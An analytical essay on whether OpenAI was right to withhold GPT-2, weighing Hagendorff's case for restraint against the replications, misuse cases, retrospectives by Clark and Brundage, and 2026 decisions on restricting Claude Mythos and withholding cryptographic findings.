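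Fake comments predate GPT-2. In 2017 a federal regulator received 22 million comments on net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content alike. About 96 per cent of them came from campaigns that swapped synonyms in and out of the same few sentences. Analysts could identify those comments afterwards by the repetition, but GPT-2's comments did not repeat a template.

The case supports Hagendorff's doubt, though not for the reason he gave. He pointed to advanced persistent threats, but Weiss called himself "a very novice coder" in the Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020). OpenAI had been fairly unconcerned about people at that skill level. Hagendorff does not mention the case in the journal version of his paper, which appeared well after the case became public.

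The example is also awkward for anyone who wants to rely on withholding, since the smallest model was enough. Weiss's first recommendation was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, which the Medicaid site did not have. According to the Harvard Gazette, several groups within the federal government were making changes by February 2020 because of his work. This response fits Hagendorff's advice to prepare society for the technology better than his advice to restrict it.

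### Machine-written disinformation in 2026

Evidence from 2026 concerns far stronger models, so it cannot show that anyone misused GPT-2, but it can show something about how the harm OpenAI feared has turned out. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

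The Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators also used the chatbot to report to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them writing campaign material with its models, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

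The Iranian campaign relied more on machine-written text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that it used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles. Its AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention, while some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described a campaign of Chinese origin against American data centres and found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

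In 2019 OpenAI worried mainly about the cost of producing text. In these campaigns the difficult part seems to have been getting anyone to trust the text or pass it on, and for that the operators needed a research centre with real staff, or bylines in real outlets. The comments about Idaho took less work, because they only had to pass as the opinions of a thousand different people. The sample of campaigns is also biased, because OpenAI can report only those it catches.

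OpenAI could catch these because ChatGPT runs on its own servers, where it can examine what users do. It could not see what people did with GPT-2 once they had downloaded it. Keeping a model on the company's servers therefore raises d in the calculation above, which is a point in favour of the central access licensing that Hagendorff recommends. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is still as hard to observe as it was in 2019.

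## Whether withholding GPT-2 made sense

OpenAI could not stop other people from training a model similar to GPT-2, and withholding the weights would achieve little if somebody else was about to publish such a model. Hagendorff rejects the general form of this objection, "someone else will", for two reasons. Moral behaviour is contagious, he argues, so researchers who hold back set an example, while those who say that others will do it anyway weaken everyone's sense of responsibility. He also denies that big advances are inevitable, and says that, at most, others might make the same advance "with a certain likelihood".

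This is logically right. Someone who makes the objection assumes that harm is as likely when the developer withholds a result (p₀) as when the developer releases it (p₁). The right-hand side of the inequality B > (p₁ − p₀) × H is then zero, so any benefit justifies release. Hagendorff only needs p₀ to be somewhat lower than p₁. But how much lower is a factual question, and he does not try to answer it for GPT-2, even though the events of 2019 provide a good deal of evidence.

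### Developers who followed OpenAI's example

Hagendorff cites research on solar panels and sustainable diets as evidence that good behaviour spreads, but these are poor models for withholding. A household that copies its neighbour's solar panels does some good even if nobody else does the same, whereas a single developer who publishes can undo the restraint of all the others. If n groups can build a model and each independently withholds it with probability q, the probability that nobody publishes is qⁿ. When q is 90 per cent, this probability is 59 per cent for five groups and 35 per cent for ten. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

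Still, several developers held models back. Hugging Face, which makes software for language models, released a chatbot demonstration in May 2019 but kept its large model private. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence published the smaller versions of Grover, their generator and detector of fake news, and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that applied for it. Rowan Zellers, one of Grover's developers, explained the decision in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) and wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired it. His statement is the clearest support for Hagendorff's claim about imitation. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM and pointed out that this was no larger than the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

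Hagendorff counts Grover and HAIM among the services that undermine restraint, whereas OpenAI, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, lists both as examples of caution like its own. They disagree because they are looking at different parts of the release. Grover's developers kept the largest model's weights from the general public but let anybody generate fake news on a website. Hagendorff has a point, since someone who wants one fake article needs only the website, although fine-tuning the model requires the weights. His complaint is a little awkward, however, because he also recommends letting people use risky models remotely. His scheme would admit only approved users, whereas these websites were open to all.

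The restraint also did not last. In September 2019 Grover's developers released their largest model to everyone, partly because other large language models were public by then. AI21 had tied its limit to what was already available, so that limit would have risen with each new release. Hagendorff does say that people imitate bad behaviour as quickly as good, but this matters more than he allows, because one publication is enough to undo the restraint of others in the field.

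### Two student replications

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the spring of 2019 using free computing power from Google. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he says he spent about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own on the project. He promised to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

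OpenAI staff talked to Leahy for an hour without changing his mind, but Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, persuaded him to keep the model to himself. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that quotes Leahy at length, shows that he still stood by most of what he had written about GPT-2. He changed his mind because he thought that someone would eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers needed to get used to respecting each other's safety concerns before then. OpenAI had given much the same reason when it called its own decision an experiment.

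Leahy gave up little by withholding his model, because it was not very good. In *Addendum*, he compares its perplexity with GPT-2's. Perplexity is one divided by the (geometric) average probability a model gives to the correct next word, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test that asks for the last word of a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and Leahy's model 109.47, or average probabilities of about 12 per cent and just under 1 per cent. The best score before GPT-2 was 99. Leahy thought his model was probably less dangerous than even the smallest GPT-2, but that its faults were easy to fix and that somebody could use it as a shortcut to a better one. He had also already published a model slightly larger than the largest OpenAI had released by then. His restraint did not last, since, according to the Wikipedia article *Connor Leahy*, he co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020, a group whose first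 aim was to replicate GPT-3.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, went ahead and published a 1.5-billion-parameter model with colleagues in *OpenGPT-2*. Its perplexity was close to GPT-2's on most test sets. The two had never worked on language models. They adapted the published code for Grover, collected their own web pages through Reddit links, and used computing that Google again provided, which they estimated would cost about 50,000 dollars. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that if they could copy it, many others could too.

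The Brown model appeared about six months after OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI delayed public access to a model of this quality by about that long. Continuing to withhold its own version until November did little to stop anyone determined to have such a model. That autumn, the software company Salesforce also released a large language model, CTRL, with an analysis of its possible effects on society. The chip maker Nvidia had by then trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters.

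Hagendorff's claim that leaps are not inevitable is harder to defend for GPT-2. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published the day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, pointed out that the model was mainly a larger version of one that the same team had published months earlier. He added that the hard part of a new technology is usually showing that it can be done, and OpenAI had just shown that. Before OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, few people knew what a model of that size could do, and Hagendorff's claim would have been much stronger then.

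### The charge of publicity-seeking

Many researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 to get attention. Howard describes academics who complained that the model was nothing remarkable and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to make it seem important. OpenAI gave critics more reason for suspicion by letting journalists try the full model while, as Zellers notes, researchers who wanted to defend against fake news could at first try only a weaker one.

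Hagendorff comes close to making this charge. He writes that scientists who withhold a result, or show it only to chosen colleagues or media representatives, may be "using this move as a marketing strategy". The description fits OpenAI's demonstrations to journalists, but he does not name OpenAI, and the remark appears in a general passage about what researchers gain from publishing. In the journal version, he adds that an organisation might call its work forbidden knowledge when it does not meet the criteria, mainly for economic reasons or to make the work seem mysterious.

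Withholding GPT-2 certainly brought publicity, whether or not that was OpenAI's motive. But such a motive would not show that the decision was wrong, since a company can withhold a model for attention and still be right that it is dangerous. It would be a better reason to demand evidence. Because withholding a model can attract attention, outsiders should not treat secrecy as a sign that the model is dangerous.

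GPT-2 is a weak example of the warning about economic motives, because OpenAI ended up giving the model away. GPT-3 is a better example. OpenAI withheld its weights in 2020 and sold access to the model. In a later submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) repeated the two reasons it had given at the time: the income would pay for its research, and it could respond to misuse more easily. Both may well have been true, but when a policy serves both safety and profit, nobody outside the company can tell how much safety influenced the decision.

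### The case for and against release in 2019

Howard makes the best early argument for release, and he begins with the cost of training the model. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train, so eighty processors could train GPT-2 in a month. Amazon rented servers with eight processors each for about 5,300 dollars a month. Ten of them would cost roughly 50,000 dollars, or perhaps 100,000 with the inevitable mistakes. The Brown students' estimate was almost the same.

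Howard thought that the worst misuse would come from a foreign government trying to sway an election, and such a government could easily spend 100,000 dollars, which small organisations could not. Withholding the weights would therefore barely slow the most dangerous users, but it would keep the weights from the people most likely to build defences, who needed the same tools to recognise machine-written propaganda. Howard was still unsure whether OpenAI should release the model, and wrote, "Frankly, I don't know." A sudden release would resemble what security experts call a zero-day, an attack that exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare, and Howard did not want to make such releases normal in AI.

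Eric Zelikman, then a student at Stanford, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to an open letter; both appeared in the online magazine The Gradient. He mainly feared astroturfing, the faking of popular support, which a language model could do cheaply by writing endless short comments that all differ. He expected somebody to publish an equivalent model within a few months, and he conceded Howard's point that governments and large corporations could build their own. Even so, he thought that the delay would give lawmakers a chance to respond and that researchers should practise this kind of decision on a model whose risks were modest.

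Zelikman and Howard agree on nearly all the facts, including the approximate date of the first copy. They disagree about who would make better use of a few months' delay, and neither has an especially strong case. Zelikman was right about astroturfing, as Max Weiss's Medicaid comments showed, but Weiss used the smallest model, so withholding the larger ones could not have prevented the comments. Howard's worry about defenders was reasonable, but OpenAI partly addressed it in May by publishing samples from all four models, which anyone could use to train a detector without the weights. Zellers would have called this insufficient because he thought a strong generator, once fine-tuned for detection, was also the best detector.

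The delay also had a downside. Zelikman quotes an OpenAI researcher, Nick Cammarata, who supported the decision but was sad about the tinkerers who could have built new applications on GPT-2. That loss is hard to measure, but it was probably modest, given how soon OpenAI released the middle sizes.

### What the people involved said later

Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI during the release and later at Anthropic, looked back on it in *Import AI 375* in June 2024. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly with much better models that came out much later, and so far with less serious effects than he had feared. OpenAI had also missed what he considers probably the most disruptive use, the mass production of poor-quality text to make money online. He thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining misuse by an evil version of OpenAI, when hardly anyone had comparable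 skills. The misuses became common only after companies built interfaces that anybody could use.

He also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments. It did test whether readers believed synthetic news, which he thinks helped, but it had no similar test for impersonation, a risk it had listed with equal confidence. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to Hagendorff, who repeats OpenAI's fears about cheap disinformation and spambots without asking what evidence supported them.

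Clark's suspicion that withholding provoked people into copying GPT-2 is more doubtful. The Brown post does read as a challenge to OpenAI. Grover is a worse example, because its developers wanted to study and detect fake news and followed OpenAI's cautious example. More importantly, the number of replications is the wrong measure, because if OpenAI had published the weights in February, everyone could have downloaded the model and few people would have bothered to replicate it. The better version of Clark's point is that replication teaches people a lasting skill in building such models. Leahy, for example, moved on from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

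Finally, Clark argues that nobody can control a technology whose price falls so fast. To be cautious, he doubles a public estimate of GPT-2's training cost to $100,000, and he calculates that by 2024 the same training cost at most $500. A 200-fold fall in five years means that the cost halved about every eight months, so copying GPT-2 became about half as expensive during the nine-month staged release. This is a strong argument against trying to withhold a model permanently, but it doesn't count against trying to gain months, which was OpenAI's aim.

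OpenAI's account has changed. In its 2024 submission, the company described the staged release as an experiment under uncertainty and said that the absence of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full model. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), it attributed its handling of GPT-2 to an outdated belief that artificial general intelligence, a system as capable as people in all areas, would arrive in one sudden jump. Under that belief, developers had to practise by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. The page now uses the phrase "outsized caution", but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier version in which the caution was "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power.

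Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, objected at once. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage called the release entirely consistent with iterative deployment, the company's current policy of releasing stronger systems step by step and learning from their use. He said that none of the caution rested on a belief in a sudden jump. He feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

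The documents of 2019 mostly support Brundage. They discuss spam, fake news and impersonation, none of which requires a sudden jump to superhuman AI. He does simplify the history, because staged release became OpenAI's policy only in May. OpenAI's newer account also has some basis, since the company said in 2019 that it wanted to set a precedent for more powerful systems. But practising for later systems is compatible with expecting steady progress, and people who expect models to improve steadily have more reason to practise early.

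Mowshowitz points out that the fears look silly only in hindsight. Nobody knew in February 2019 what effects a public model of that quality would have, and a gradual release was a way to find out. He goes too far when he says that OpenAI could still turn the model off during the gradual release, because OpenAI could not recall the model sizes it had already released.

### Two decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was far better than earlier models at hacking software. The organisations were given access so that they could secure their own systems. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether the model was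 much better at finding flaws in practice.

People again suspected hype, but this time outsiders had measurements to argue about, and the more alarming half of the claim held up. Defenders could also use the delay to repair software flaws they learned about, whereas in 2019 nobody could repair the public's willingness to believe a fake news story. The restriction was short. On 9 June, Anthropic launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*). OpenAI could not have added such safeguards to GPT-2 once people had the weights.

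The other case matches one of Hagendorff's examples. He cites a 2019 article on ethics in mathematics whose authors asked mathematicians what they would do if they found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break widely used encryption. They typically answered that they would post it on a preprint server immediately because they had a right to publish their work. Hagendorff took this as a sign of how easily researchers can bypass responsible disclosure, the computer security practice of not publicizing a flaw until a fix is ready.

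Anthropic and OpenAI did the reverse on 5 December 2026, when they announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. *The Record* reported that month, in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

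The case for secrecy is much stronger here than it was for GPT-2. An independent authority has confirmed the danger, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers, so the secrecy can end once people have switched to those. But the objection that others will reproduce the work is also stronger, since two companies have already found weaknesses independently, and every other capable group now knows from their announcement that there is something to look for. Both companies have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027. Other organisations have to decide how fast to follow without knowing which of their algorithms are weak.
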